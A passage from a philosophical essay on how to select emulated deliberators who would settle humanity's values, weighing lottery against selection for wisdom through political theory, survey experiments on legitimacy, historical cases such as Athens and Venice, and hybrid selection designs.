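On the authorship reading, a public vote on the criteria would be a real gain, because it would let people authorise the standard by which others will settle values for them. On the discovery reading, the vote would let the public's moral errors shape the exam. For example, a public that saw nothing wrong with factory farming would be unlikely to ask for people who had thought carefully about animals.

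### Decisions that nobody can repeal

These arguments are about governments, whose mistakes a later government can usually reverse. But the deliberators might settle values that bind every later generation. At first this seems to favour Brennan. If passengers have a claim to a competent pilot, then everyone affected by a decision about the whole future has a claim to competent deliberators. Far more people would be affected, and nobody could correct the deliberators' mistakes.

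Irreversibility is also a problem for Brennan's position. He argues that people should use whichever of democracy and epistocracy turns out to perform better. He does not claim to know that epistocracy does, because its most promising forms are untried. A country could try an epistocratic council for twenty years and abolish it if it failed, but organisers who must choose one group for one final decision cannot see how the group performs before it is too late to choose another. A mistake in the exam or by the people who passed it would be permanent.

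A simplified comparison shows the value of being able to repeal a decision. Suppose a wise panel has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the right values, and its choice binds ten generations. The chance that all ten live under the wrong values is then 20 per cent. Suppose instead that each generation decides for itself, with only a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. On average, six generations would live under the right values, compared with eight under the panel. But the chance that all ten would get it wrong is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about one in ten thousand. Real generations inherit each other's errors, so the true chance would be much higher, but letting each generation decide would still spread the risk.

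In a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, Estlund argues that majority rule subjects a minority to the majority only on each separate decision, whereas unequal voting subjects some people to others formally and permanently. But if a decision cannot be repealed, those who lose the vote lose it for good, and people born later never had a vote. Ordinary democracy then loses much of its advantage over unequal voting. A one-off lottery lacks that advantage from the start.

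The two philosophers' principles seem to imply the same default. If nobody can show that a body is competent, or justify its authority in terms that qualified people accept, it may not decide. For the deliberators, this would mean postponing irreversible steps wherever possible and limiting the group to questions that cannot wait. That would weaken the case for a small, fast group. But the default gives no guidance if a country or company is about to act irreversibly anyway, because waiting would then also settle the matter.

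### Guerrero's case for a lottery

Guerrero's defence of lottocracy starts from a problem he sees in elections, which he calls capture. He argues that voters know too little about policy to judge what their representatives have done, so officials can serve rich and organised groups without losing their seats. He proposes instead a set of single-issue legislatures made up of adults chosen by lot, who would hear from experts, deliberate and make law.

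The argument for choosing people by lot has three parts. First, people chosen this way owe nothing to donors and have no campaign to pay for, so they should be harder to capture. Second, a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power, which elections do not. Third, the resulting body resembles the people it governs. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, Landa and Pevnick cite figures Guerrero gave in 2014 for the United States Congress, where nearly half the members were worth more than a million dollars, over 80 per cent were men, and more than half were lawyers or bankers.

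All three parts seem to apply to the deliberators too. Anyone who could influence a decision about what humanity should value would have a great deal to gain. If organisers select for wisdom, the obvious person to bribe is whoever certifies it, a role that doesn't exist in a properly conducted draw.

This equality is limited, though. With about eight billion people and a hundred places, each person's chance of being drawn is about one in 80 million, and future people have no chance. The chances would also be unequal in practice, because most people invited to citizens' assemblies decline. The average acceptance rate is about 15 per cent, and for some large assemblies it has been below 4 per cent. Even fewer people would probably agree to be scanned.

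### Capture after the draw

Landa and Pevnick argue that a lottery changes the timing of capture more than its likelihood. An industry can build a reputation for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators who helped it. Elected politicians have some reason to resist, because they want to be re-elected. Someone drawn by lot knows they will leave office regardless, so selling a vote may be the best way to profit from the position. Rich groups could also try to influence public opinion before the draw, since any member of the public might be chosen.

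The good behaviour of existing assemblies is weak evidence against this worry. Landa and Pevnick point out that discussion works well there partly because little depends on it. People have little reason to bribe the members of a body that only gives advice.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Some historical systems punished officials chosen by lot who abused their position or made bad decisions. But threats of punishment would change who agrees to serve, leaving a group bolder or keener on fame than the public. Compulsory service would prevent this, but Landa and Pevnick think it takes too much freedom from the people drawn. Compelling anyone to undergo a destructive brain scan would be unacceptable.

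The length of service is also a trade-off. Members who serve briefly depend on officials who know the subject better and can wait for them to leave. Members who serve for a long time give outside interests more time to cultivate them. The deliberators would serve very long terms in subjective time but only a few weeks in calendar time, so outsiders might find it hard to reach them. Whoever ran the hardware could reach them easily and would also decide what happened to them afterwards. That would give the host more leverage over an emulation than an oil company has over a legislator. This danger is the same whether a lottery or a certifier chose the group.

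Landa and Pevnick prefer well-designed elections, and in their other article they argue that representative democracy can bring unusually competent people to power without anyone having to certify them. The two mechanisms they describe depend on further elections, which give officials a reason to behave well and let voters replace poor ones. Neither would work for a group elected once to make a single final decision. Their argument is therefore better as criticism of a lottery than as support for electing the deliberators.

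Guerrero's critics also complain that he leaves open who selects the experts advising the assembly and how far its members should trust them. Professional qualifications narrow the choice on technical questions, but choosing advisers on moral questions raises the credentials problem again. Members who are unsure of themselves may simply follow the advisers they are given.

### What the people who are not drawn are asked to do

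Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, two prominent critics of lottocracy, object that people who are not drawn are expected to defer blindly to those who are. Voters can judge what their elected representatives have done and remove them. Under a pure lottocracy, citizens may criticise or protest, but their judgement has no formal role unless they are drawn. According to Landa and Pevnick, Lafont argued in earlier work that this is a failure of legitimacy, because citizens cannot tell whether the policies they live under rest on reasons they could accept.

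Defenders of the lottery answer that the members are people like you, so they will decide roughly as you would have decided with the same time and information. This argument applies only to the group as a whole, and only when its members agree. A French opponent of assisted dying can reply that the convention members most like her voted against it. Random selection gives her no special reason to accept the majority's view, and no evidence that the majority is right.

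On the discovery reading, if the experts really are experts, following them makes you more likely to be right. That is a reason to defer to them, though it doesn't give them a right to rule. Following a random group has this advantage only to the extent that its members learned something while deliberating. But learning also makes them less like the people outside the group, and that resemblance was the reason for trusting them. On the authorship reading, deference is a problem under either rule, because other people are settling your values.

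Landemore's argument from diversity does not remove this difficulty, since it concerns how well a group decides. Aristotle thought that many people together may judge better than the wisest few. Estlund points out that even if Aristotle is right, the many could contribute their arguments and then leave the vote to the wise. Organisers could likewise invite the whole world to send arguments to a hundred philosophers. That might improve the philosophers' conclusions, but it would not give the philosophers authority to decide for everyone.

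### What the values inherit from the choice of people

Each way of choosing deliberators leaves a particular weakness in the resulting values. If a certifier chooses them, anyone who rejects the certifier has a reason to reject the values. If a panel of exemplars concludes that humanity should leave most of the universe uninhabited, people who dislike this will ask who nominated the panel, what the nominators believed about nature, and whom they passed over. They may be right to ask, because a certifier's outlook can easily shift a panel. The dispute would also last as long as the values did, because no later discovery is likely to show that the certifier chose well.

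A group chosen by lot leaves less to investigate, but most people neither chose nor authorised its values. Chance also matters more than people may expect. If humanity divides 55 to 45 on some question, a random group of 100 will contain an outright majority for the less popular view about 13 per cent of the time. If the members kept their opinions, they would then commit everyone to the view that most people reject. With a thousand members, the figure would fall below 0.1 per cent, which is a reason to prefer a larger group even if it is slower.

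On the discovery reading, neither weakness affects whether the values are correct, since a dubious certifier may still have picked the right people and a group drawn by lot may find the truth by luck. The weaknesses matter because outsiders need some reason to believe the group found the correct values, and because correctness alone does not give the group a right to decide. They are more serious on the authorship reading, where the values are supposed to belong to the people who live by them.

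### Consent after the fact

Legitimacy might come from humanity's consent to the outcome rather than from how the deliberators were chosen. A patient's consent authorises an operation, whoever recommended the surgeon. Rousseau thought that only the people can enact their laws, and that the person who drafts them should have no power to do so. If the deliberators only made a proposal, and humanity then voted on it, their right to decide would no longer matter much. Organisers could choose them for the quality of the proposals they were likely to make, which would remove one of the main objections to selecting for wisdom.

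The vote would have to be a real choice. People who approve a proposal only because they have heard that the people who wrote it are wise are deferring as blindly as before. Voters might also approve almost anything if the alternative were chaos, so the organisers would have to say what would happen after a rejection. And a group with centuries of practice in argument might be able to persuade the public of false claims. Estlund separates practical legitimacy, the support a ruler needs to govern, from moral legitimacy, and points out that rulers can win practical legitimacy by deception. A large majority would be good evidence of moral legitimacy only if voters had heard the best objections from people independent of the deliberators.

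If 60 per cent approve a proposal in a fair vote, the other 40 per cent have not consented. Estlund's argument from "normative consent" might cover them. If someone offers you a chance to consent to an authority, and it would be morally wrong to refuse, then you are bound as though you had agreed. He thinks this could justify a decent jury system in a society with no other criminal courts, because refusing to accept it would be wrong. The argument is controversial, and he applies it only to authority, not to every kind of interference. It would help the deliberators only if refusing their proposal were clearly wrong, and it does not seem wrong to refuse to fix humanity's values permanently on the word of a hundred people whose reliability nobody can check.

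On the discovery reading, ratification gives the organisers permission to act but very little evidence that the proposal is right. If most people wrongly dismiss the suffering of animals, they may vote down a correct proposal, and the organisers would have to choose between acting rightly and acting with authority. Estlund's view implies that they should accept the rejection and keep arguing. On the authorship reading, a proposal that people reject after hearing the reasons has failed, and approval almost amounts to success, at least for those who approve. The case for adding a ratifying body is therefore stronger on this reading.

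Neither reading solves the problem that later generations cannot vote before they exist. Each generation could vote in its turn, but only on arrangements it can still change. Ratification could therefore legitimise values that humanity adopts provisionally and keeps under review. For an irreversible step, it provides at most the consent of the people alive at the time.

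## Surveys of whom the public would accept

A vote to ratify the deliberators' values would succeed only if most people were willing to accept those values. Two kinds of survey give some idea of when people accept decisions that others make for them. In opinion surveys, researchers describe a kind of body and ask people whether it should make decisions. In survey experiments, they give randomly divided groups different accounts of who made a decision, then ask how fair the process was or how willing people are to accept the result.

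Opinion surveys and experiments both measure perceived legitimacy, which is separate from the moral right to decide. Surveys show how popular an idea is, but people may answer without imagining how they would feel if a decision went against them. Experiments can present every respondent with an unfavorable decision and test how much it matters who made it, but the case is usually invented and respondents think about it for a few minutes.

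### Support for assemblies chosen by lot

*Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 15,000 adults in 15 Western European countries in the spring of 2020. Respondents rated the idea of having citizens drawn by lot make decisions instead of politicians, on a scale from 0 (very bad idea) to 10 (very good idea).

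The average answer was 4.32, a little below the midpoint. About 18 per cent of people chose 0, 14 per cent chose 5 and only 6 per cent chose 10. Answers were similar in most countries, and people in countries that had held more assemblies were no more favourable than people elsewhere.

Pilet and colleagues deliberately asked about binding decisions, which made the question demanding, because most real assemblies only give advice. People might approve of an advisory body merely because it seems harmless, and earlier research had found more support for advisory assemblies. A binding assembly is also closer to the deliberators' situation.

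Support was higher among people with less education, lower incomes and a poor opinion of political elites. It was also about 1.9 points higher among those who felt least competent in politics than among those who felt most competent, after allowing for other differences. The people who usually agree to serve in assemblies are roughly the opposite, so a lottery that lets people decline would tend to underrepresent those who like the idea most.

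People's support also depended on what they expected an assembly to decide. The researchers asked respondents for their views on European integration, immigration and social benefits, then told half of them how many people in their country agreed with a statement on each issue. Someone who learns that most people share their view can expect a randomly chosen assembly to take their side.

People who learned that most of the country shared their view on Europe or immigration became only slightly more favourable to assemblies. The published estimates imply that someone who shares a view with 70 per cent of the country would rate an assembly higher than someone who shares a view with 30 per cent, by about 0.2 points on Europe and 0.35 points on immigration. The immigration estimate is also statistically uncertain. On social benefits, the link between holding the majority view and favouring assemblies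 was much stronger, but it also appeared among people who had not seen the figures. Pilet and colleagues think these people could guess what the majority believed, but people who think well of social benefits may like assemblies for some other reason.

### Support for rule by experts

Rule by experts looks more popular. LSE (2016) reports that in 2015, 83 per cent of Poles, 84 per cent of Romanians and more than half of Americans favoured having unelected experts make political decisions. In Cyprus, support had risen from under 30 per cent in 2008 to about 54 per cent.

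These percentages can't be compared directly with an average of 4.32 out of 10, which comes from a different question asked in different countries. Respondents may also have different experts in mind, such as an economist at a central bank or a retired judge.

Bertsou and Caramani (2022), in *People haven't had enough of experts*, examined how support for expert government relates to populism, the view that politics should follow the will of ordinary people, in nine European democracies. They found that supporters of experts tend to be educated and urban, whereas Pilet and colleagues found that support for assemblies was higher among the less educated. Each way of choosing deliberators might therefore disappoint a different part of the public.

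According to *Why do people like technocrats*, voters who favour experts do so partly because they think politicians seeking re-election give in to particular interests. Many supporters of assemblies also think badly of politicians. Both kinds of survey may therefore measure dislike of politicians as much as trust in the alternative. Organisers choosing between a lottery and the wise need a direct comparison of the two, preferably on a moral question.

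### Experts and citizens on euthanasia

A Finnish experiment comes close to this. In December 2017, Finland's parliament was considering a citizens' proposal to legalise euthanasia. Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2019), in *A matter of life or death*, asked 1,243 Finns to imagine that a group had discussed the issue and made a recommendation. Depending on the version, the group was experts, ordinary citizens or members of parliament, and it recommended for or against allowing euthanasia. Half the versions included a short argument for the recommendation.

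Respondents then rated the legitimacy of the process on an index from 0 to 1. With every version weighted equally, experts averaged 0.52, citizens 0.50 and politicians 0.48. Experts and citizens both scored significantly higher than politicians on this index, but only experts did so on a separate question about confidence in political decision-making.

The recommendation itself mattered far more. Processes that produced the recommendation a respondent wanted averaged 0.56, and those that produced the opposite averaged 0.45, a gap about five times that between experts and citizens. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, likewise found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference.

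Giving reasons did not help overall. Without an argument, people who got the recommendation they wanted approved of the process by 0.11 more than those who did not. With an argument, the gap grew to 0.19, mostly because people who got what they wanted approved even more. This casts doubt on the idea that deliberators could win people over by publishing their reasons. But the arguments in the experiment were only two sentences long and repeated familiar points from public debate, such as the warning that euthanasia is a slippery slope. Christensen and colleagues suggest that decision-makers would do better to answer people's specific concerns, which deliberators with plenty of time could try to do.

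The experiment also provides less evidence about a lottery than it may seem to. The text described the citizens as "ordinary" but did not mention selection by lot. About 71 per cent of respondents already favoured euthanasia and only 10 per cent opposed it, so most of those who got an unwelcome recommendation held the majority view.

### How losers judge the process

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling up*, studied only people on the losing side of a decision. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then described an imaginary decision that went against each respondent's view. In some versions parliament made the decision, and in others voters made it in a referendum. In two-thirds of the versions, a citizens' assembly chosen by lot had first recommended one side or the other.

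The table shows the losers' average ratings from 0 to 10, calculated from the published estimates.

| How the decision was made | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum alone | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, overruling an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |
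| Referendum, following an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |

When parliament followed an assembly, people on the losing side thought the process was 1.2 points fairer than when parliament acted alone, even though the assembly had also recommended against them. When parliament overruled an assembly that had taken their side, the assembly made little difference and did no clear harm. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, which reports a separate experiment with 1,308 people, also found that involving an assembly can substantially increase perceived legitimacy.

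However, a referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, so for organisers who want losers to accept the result, these figures support a ratifying vote more strongly than a lottery. An assembly improved ratings of the process among people with little trust in politicians but made little difference among those with more trust.

It is also unclear how much of the assembly's benefit comes from the lottery. Germann and colleagues compared an assembly with no assembly, and did not test a panel of experts or volunteers. In *The right kind of participation*, Jacobs and Kaufmann found that people saw a process with an assembly as more legitimate than one in which citizens had no part, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone who chose to take part. People may care that citizens are involved but not care much how they are chosen. If so, the fairness of the draw, which is so important in philosophical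 defences of lotteries, may do little to win public acceptance.

### People like us who know more

A lottery produces a group that resembles the public, while selection for wisdom is supposed to produce a group that knows more. *The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2017), a Norwegian survey experiment, suggests that people want both. Respondents were more willing to accept a group's decision when its members were like them, and when its members were chosen for their expertise. They also reacted less negatively to unwelcome decisions when the group's members were like them.

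This cushioning would help the deliberators, who are likely to disappoint many people whatever they conclude. But it depends on which similarities people notice. *Where you sit is where you stand* (2022) tested whether people judge democracy more favourably when politicians have a similar education to their own, and found only limited evidence that they do. A panel of philosophers might therefore lose little public acceptance by being highly educated, and more by seeming different from the public in other ways, such as religion or nationality. However, the experiment concerned elected politicians, whom voters can remove.

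### Would people accept moral authorities?

None of these studies asks separately about ethicists, religious leaders or moral exemplars. The experts in the Finnish experiment were unspecified, and Christensen and colleagues note that respondents might have thought of philosophers, doctors or people with terminal illnesses.

People can trust experts on the facts without deferring to their moral judgments. Support for "experts" on euthanasia may mostly reflect trust in doctors' medical knowledge, so it is weak evidence that the public would let philosophers settle humanity's values.

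Respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers countries in most parts of the world, rate how essential it is to democracy that religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws. A person can want clergy to interpret existing laws without wanting them to decide what humanity should value, and a Catholic and a Muslim who both rate this role as essential presumably have different clergy in mind.

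A survey experiment could compare these authorities directly by attributing the same conclusion about animal welfare to moral philosophers, religious leaders, people famous for their goodness, or citizens drawn by lot. Researchers could also tell some respondents that the decision was permanent. If support for the philosophers was much lower among those respondents, existing surveys would be a poor guide to how the public would receive the deliberators.

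### Permanent decisions and people outside Europe

Most of the evidence comes from Western Europe, and the 15 countries in Pilet and colleagues' survey contain only about one in twenty of the world's people. *Technocratic Attitudes in the World*, by Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, extends the research on experts to 17 polities, including some outside the West. Organisers would need similar research on lotteries and moral authorities before claiming to know what humanity would accept. People who have lived under corrupt politicians, for instance, might welcome a lottery, which Danes and Norwegians are relatively unenthusiastic about, or they might assume that someone had rigged it.

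Respondents also judge familiar kinds of bodies and decisions. Ireland has held several citizens' assemblies, yet 22 per cent of the people in Germann and colleagues' experiment could not remember whether the process they had just read about included one. Nobody has experience of emulated people who deliberate for subjective centuries, so opinions about such a group would probably be unstable, and could depend more on views of emulation than on how the members were selected.

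Losing is also easier to bear when it is temporary. An Irish voter who dislikes a basic income can hope that a later government will abolish it, so people may well be less accepting of a decision that nobody can repeal than they were of the decisions in these experiments.

People are much more likely to approve when they welcome the outcome. On the discovery reading, this is a further reason not to treat public approval as evidence that the deliberators are right. Approval counts for more on the authorship reading, but a favourable first reaction would not be enough. People would have to keep accepting these values after hearing the objections and living with the consequences.

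Lasting acceptance would also make the values more stable, because fewer people would try to overturn them and keeping them in place would take less force. Organisers therefore have a practical reason to care about perceived legitimacy, although mistaken values would be just as stable if they were as widely accepted.

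## Rules that combine a lottery with selection for wisdom

Organisers can combine a lottery with selection. Several cities and at least one university have done so, usually because they wanted competent officials but did not trust anyone to pick them.

### Athens and Venice

Athenians filled most public offices by lot in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. Male citizens over thirty put their names forward, and a draw decided among them, so a rich family had nobody to bribe. Each winner then faced an examination called the dokimasia. The examiners asked whether his parents were citizens, whether he treated them well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. This kept out people who had neglected their duties, but it did not test whether a man could do the job. One-year terms limited the harm a bad official could do. When an official's term ended, ten accountants checked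 his handling of public money and a second board heard any other complaints.

The Athenians elected their generals, however, and could re-elect them year after year. Generals win or lose battles, so voters had a record to judge them by. The Athenians filled most other offices by lot, subject to a minimum standard, which is a reasonable response to the credentials problem. Even the minimum standard was open to abuse. After the civil war of 404–403 BC, speakers at the examinations that applied it attacked candidates for having sided with the oligarchs.

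Venetians alternated lots and votes to choose the electors of their head of state, the doge. From 1268 the Great Council drew 30 of its members by lot and reduced them to 9 by a second draw. The 9 elected 40 men, and a draw reduced the 40 to 12. The 12 elected 25, and a draw left 9. The 9 elected 45, and a draw left 11. The 11 elected the 41 men who elected the doge.

The draws stopped factions from knowing in advance whose votes they needed to buy. The votes meant that chance alone did not decide the outcome, and they required large majorities, such as seven of the first nine. A faction with half the council would get seven or more of nine drawn places only about 9 per cent of the time, so it could rarely fill the next stage with its supporters.

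*How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison between Venice, which stayed stable, and Genoa, which adopted such rules much later and suffered repeated civil wars. This is only weak evidence for the rules, because the two cities differed in many other ways. The procedure protected Venice's noble families from each other, but membership of the Great Council was hereditary after 1297, so everyone else had no chance of being chosen.

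The University of Basel reversed the Athenian order by selecting candidates first and drawing lots afterwards. A law of 1718 required this because powerful families had been placing their own candidates in professorships. If more than three candidates were eligible, the electors were divided by lot into three groups. Each group nominated one candidate by secret ballot, and the professor was drawn by lot from the three nominees.

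### Experiments with leaders chosen by lot

Psychologists have tested whether groups work better when their leader is chosen at random. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) gave small groups a survival task, such as deciding which items would be most useful after an accident in the desert. Some groups had a randomly chosen leader. In others, according to Martin (2003), the members picked a leader informally, or the researchers appointed whoever scored highest on a leadership questionnaire. A blog post, *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, notes that the "random" leader was really the member whose surname came first alphabetically.

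Groups with randomly chosen leaders did better than groups with systematically chosen ones. In a second experiment, groups with random leaders also did better than groups without a leader, and their members kept more closely to the group's decision. Martin adds that members of these groups thought their group was less effective, and that nobody the researchers asked predicted the outcome correctly. Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders who have been singled out as superior may assert themselves at the expense of the group's shared identity.

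*(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown* (Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) reports that these two experiments involved 188 and 167 participants. The researchers repeated the test with 119 women at a Delhi college, in 21 groups. Each group ranked fifteen items by usefulness in a desert, and the researchers measured how far the ranking was from an expert ranking, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 112. Groups with randomly chosen leaders averaged 82.3, groups without leaders 86.2, and groups led by the top scorer on a questionnaire 87.0.

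This is weak support. The researchers analysed 119 separate scores, but everyone in a group shared the same ranking, so each condition had only seven independent results. All three kinds of group also did worse than chance, since fifteen items in random order would be about 75 points from the expert ranking on average.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Ahuja and colleagues describe a 1965 experiment in which groups did best under a leader chosen for ability at the task, and a 2014 experiment in which elected leaders improved results more than random ones. Researchers whose work was publicised by IZA, a labour economics institute, recommend choosing managers for skills such as decision-making rather than for ambition to lead. When selected leaders do badly, it may therefore be because they were selected for the wrong quality, and a lottery would not be the only way to fix that.

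### Drawing from the top three

Berger and colleagues tested the Basel method directly. They put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave everyone a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. In another third, the leader was drawn by lot from all six members, and in the rest, from the top three scorers.

Each leader then divided money between themselves and the other five. An equal split gave everyone 210 units. The default gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. The two selfish options gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, or the leader 370 and the others only 10 each. The total shrank as the leader's share grew, from 1,260 units under the equal split to 420 under the most selfish option.

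The researchers counted leaders as overconfident if they overestimated their own quiz score, and expected competition to make these leaders conceited. The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish option.

| How the leader was chosen | Leaders' average quiz score | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 15.5 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Draw among the top three | 12.1 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
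| Draw among all six | 11.8 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Overconfident leaders behaved much better when they owed their position partly to luck. When Berger and colleagues described the top-scorer rule to 56 other students, only four thought a selfish split was appropriate, so the top scorers were not just taking what others thought they deserved.

But the other leaders showed the reverse pattern, which the researchers call inconclusive and leave for future work. Across all leaders, the method of selection made almost no difference to selfishness. Drawing from the top three also lost about half of the top scorers' quiz advantage over their groups. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a final draw may restrain people who think too highly of themselves. This could matter for a panel whose members have all heard that they are the wisest people alive, though dividing a pot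 of money once is very different from deliberating for centuries.

### A hundred places under four designs

Organisers could combine lots and selection in at least four ways. To compare them, suppose that 30 per cent of humanity thinks nobody should ever settle other star systems, and that a certifier who shares this view uses every power the rules allow to promote it. The table shows how many of a hundred places would go, on average, to people who hold the view under each.

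| Design | How organisers fill the places | Places for the certifier's view |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, then draw | A screen excludes one person in ten, and 100 are drawn from the rest | 33 |
| Draw, then train | 100 are drawn from everyone, then taught | 30 before training |
| Draft, then ratify | 20 are selected to write proposals, 80 are drawn to vote on them | All 20 drafters, 24 of the 80 voters |
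| One mixed body | 50 are selected and 50 are drawn | 65 |

An honest certifier would have the same powers. If the minority is right about the stars, these figures measure how far each design lets a wise certifier correct a widely shared mistake. Organisers who give a certifier the power to correct such mistakes also give them the power to impose a view.

### Screening out the unfit

In the first design, the certifier is an examiner who applies a minimum standard, such as basic factual knowledge and no financial stake in the outcome. If the examiner excluded a tenth of humanity, and everyone excluded disagreed with the examiner, the minority would still make up only 30 of every 90 people left, or a third. If the examiner could exclude half of humanity, the minority could make up 30 of every 50 and hold a majority of the places. The share of people the examiner may exclude therefore matters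 at least as much as the wording of the test.

Legitimacy would come from giving everyone who passes an equal chance, and from a standard that even those who fail could accept. Excluding a tenth of humanity before the draw would mean telling some 800 million people that they are unfit. If organisers instead examined people after the draw, as the Athenians did, they would need to examine only about 111 people to fill a hundred places, and outsiders could scrutinise each of the eleven exclusions.

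This design limits the damage a certifier can do, but it also achieves the least, since the average member would be only slightly wiser than the public.

### Training people after the draw

Claudio López-Guerra's "enfranchisement lottery" is the best-developed version of the second design, although he proposes it for choosing voters. Before each election, a lottery would select a random sample of citizens, and only they could vote. They would first learn about the candidates, for example by questioning experts and discussing what they hear. In *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, López-Guerra (2021) argues that the sample would initially have the same makeup as the electorate, and that this training would change only how much its members know.

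Jason Brennan doubts that a few days of discussion can teach voters basic microeconomics, which undergraduates often still don't understand after a semester. López-Guerra replies that voters need to know what a policy will probably do, but not the theory behind the prediction. Fifty randomly chosen economics professors could rate each candidate's economic plans, and voters could read the ratings in a minute.

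Emulated deliberators would have years to learn, which largely answers Brennan's objection. López-Guerra's reply helps them less. In a review of López-Guerra's 2014 book, *Democracy and Disenfranchisement*, Flanders notes that the training teaches facts, not values. Fifty economists chosen at random can say whether a tax cut is likely to raise growth, but philosophers chosen the same way would probably disagree about whether humanity should spread to other stars.

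The certifier in this design is whoever chooses the teachers. The legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that the people who design the training will have every opportunity and incentive to skew it. López-Guerra accepts this, but answers that someone could bias a competence test just as easily. In the invented case, 30 of the 100 members drawn hold the certifier's view, so the teachers would have to convert 21 of the other 70 to produce a majority. No rule can cap the number of conversions, because changing people's minds is part of the training's purpose. Polls before and after the training could measure how far opinion moved, but not whether good arguments were the cause.

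Legitimacy comes from the equal chance of being drawn. López-Guerra compares his voters to lottery winners who become billionaires for a day. They do not become anyone's superiors, because they will be ordinary again tomorrow and anyone could win the next draw. This defence depends on repeated draws, so it does not apply if organisers draw one group to settle humanity's values for good.

Critics object even to the repeated version. Flanders points out that someone already well informed could reasonably ask why they should lose their vote, and *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* argues that the proposal conflicts with basic democratic principles. In *The enfranchisement lottery* (2011), López-Guerra himself judged universal suffrage better on balance because people are more likely to see it as fair. He later claimed only that no rival voting system is clearly better than the lottery.

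### Letting the wise draft and a drawn body ratify

In the third design, twenty selected people write proposals and eighty people drawn by lot accept or reject them. Athenians did something similar in the fourth century BC, when panels of citizens called nomothetai approved or repealed permanent laws. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* argues that random selection contributes most when it chooses citizens to act as impartial guardians of a system, a role close to that of the eighty.

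The certifier selects the twenty drafters and could choose only allies. If these drafters proposed staying out of other star systems, about 24 of the eighty drawn members would support them at first. They would need 41 votes, so they would have to persuade about 17 people who disagreed. This vote is a check on the drafters, but only on what they propose. If they never propose settling the stars, the eighty cannot approve it. Organisers could reduce the drafters' control over what reaches a vote by letting the drawn members demand a proposal on any question, or by appointing rival teams of drafters.

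As with ratification by all humanity, legitimacy would come from approval, but eighty people would approve the result on everyone else's behalf. They would need enough time to follow the drafters' reasons, or they could do little more than trust the drafters.

### Seating both in one body

The fourth design combines fifty selected people and fifty people drawn by lot in a single group. The simulations of mixed groups support this design, since adding a few of the best solvers to a random group rarely did harm. *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* (2024) also argues that assemblies drawn by lot can be valuable additions to elected and appointed institutions, even if their members have no special knowledge or virtue.

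This design gives the certifier the most power over votes. If the certifier filled the fifty reserved places with allies who shared a view held by 30 per cent of humanity, about fifteen of the drawn members would also hold that view, giving it a majority with 65 votes. Even 29 reserved places would be enough for a narrow majority on average. An honest certifier with a biased test could cause a similar shift.

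The mixture also makes legitimacy harder to explain. If a proposal passes only because of the selected half, people who reject the certifier can object as they would to a panel chosen entirely for wisdom. Organisers could answer this objection by requiring a majority in each half. The certifier's side would then need the votes of 26 of the fifty drawn members, 15 of whom would support it from the start. Unlike the eighty ratifiers, the drawn members could also make their own proposals.

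### Comparing two separate panels

Emulation would also let organisers run two panels of a hundred, one drawn by lot and one selected for wisdom, at the same speed and with the same library. They could keep the panels apart and compare their conclusions. There are no emulations to test this on, so the case for it rests on argument alone.

The organisers would first need to know how much a panel's conclusions depend on accident. They could start two copies of the same hundred people from the same moment, changing only the order in which they read the material. If the copies disagreed, the organisers could learn very little about the method of selection from a disagreement between the drawn and selected panels.

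Agreement between the two panels would be some evidence that they were right. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and each panel has a 70 per cent chance of finding the right one. If the panels err independently and reach the same answer, the chance that it is right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent.

But their members would have grown up in the same era. Suppose that half the time both panels simply follow an assumption of that era, which is also right 70 per cent of the time. Agreement then raises the chance of being right only to about 75 per cent. In much of Europe in 1600, a panel of theologians and a panel drawn by lot would probably have agreed that witches deserved punishment. Keeping the panels apart cannot remove what their members learned before they were scanned. Agreement is more useful for ruling out errors caused by the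 selection method, since neither the certifier's bias nor the public's lack of training would easily explain a conclusion both panels reached.

On the authorship reading, a shared upbringing is less of a problem for people alive at the time, because the values are meant to suit them. Agreement would also show that the result did not depend on who chose the panel. Later generations, who grew up differently, could still object.

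If the panels disagreed, the organisers could look for the source of the disagreement. If it was about facts, outsiders could check them. If it was about arguments, the organisers could copy both panels and show each copy the other panel's reasons, leaving the originals untouched. If the copies of the panel drawn by lot changed their minds and the copies of the selected panel did not, the selected panel might have better arguments, or it might only be more persuasive.

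The panels could still disagree about values after all this, so the organisers would need a rule for deciding what happens next. They could let humanity vote between the two reports, or forbid any irreversible step unless both panels approve it. The second rule gives each panel a veto and favours leaving things as they are. The organisers should announce their rule before the panels begin. If they wait until they have read both reports, they can pick the panel they agree with, which would make them the certifier.
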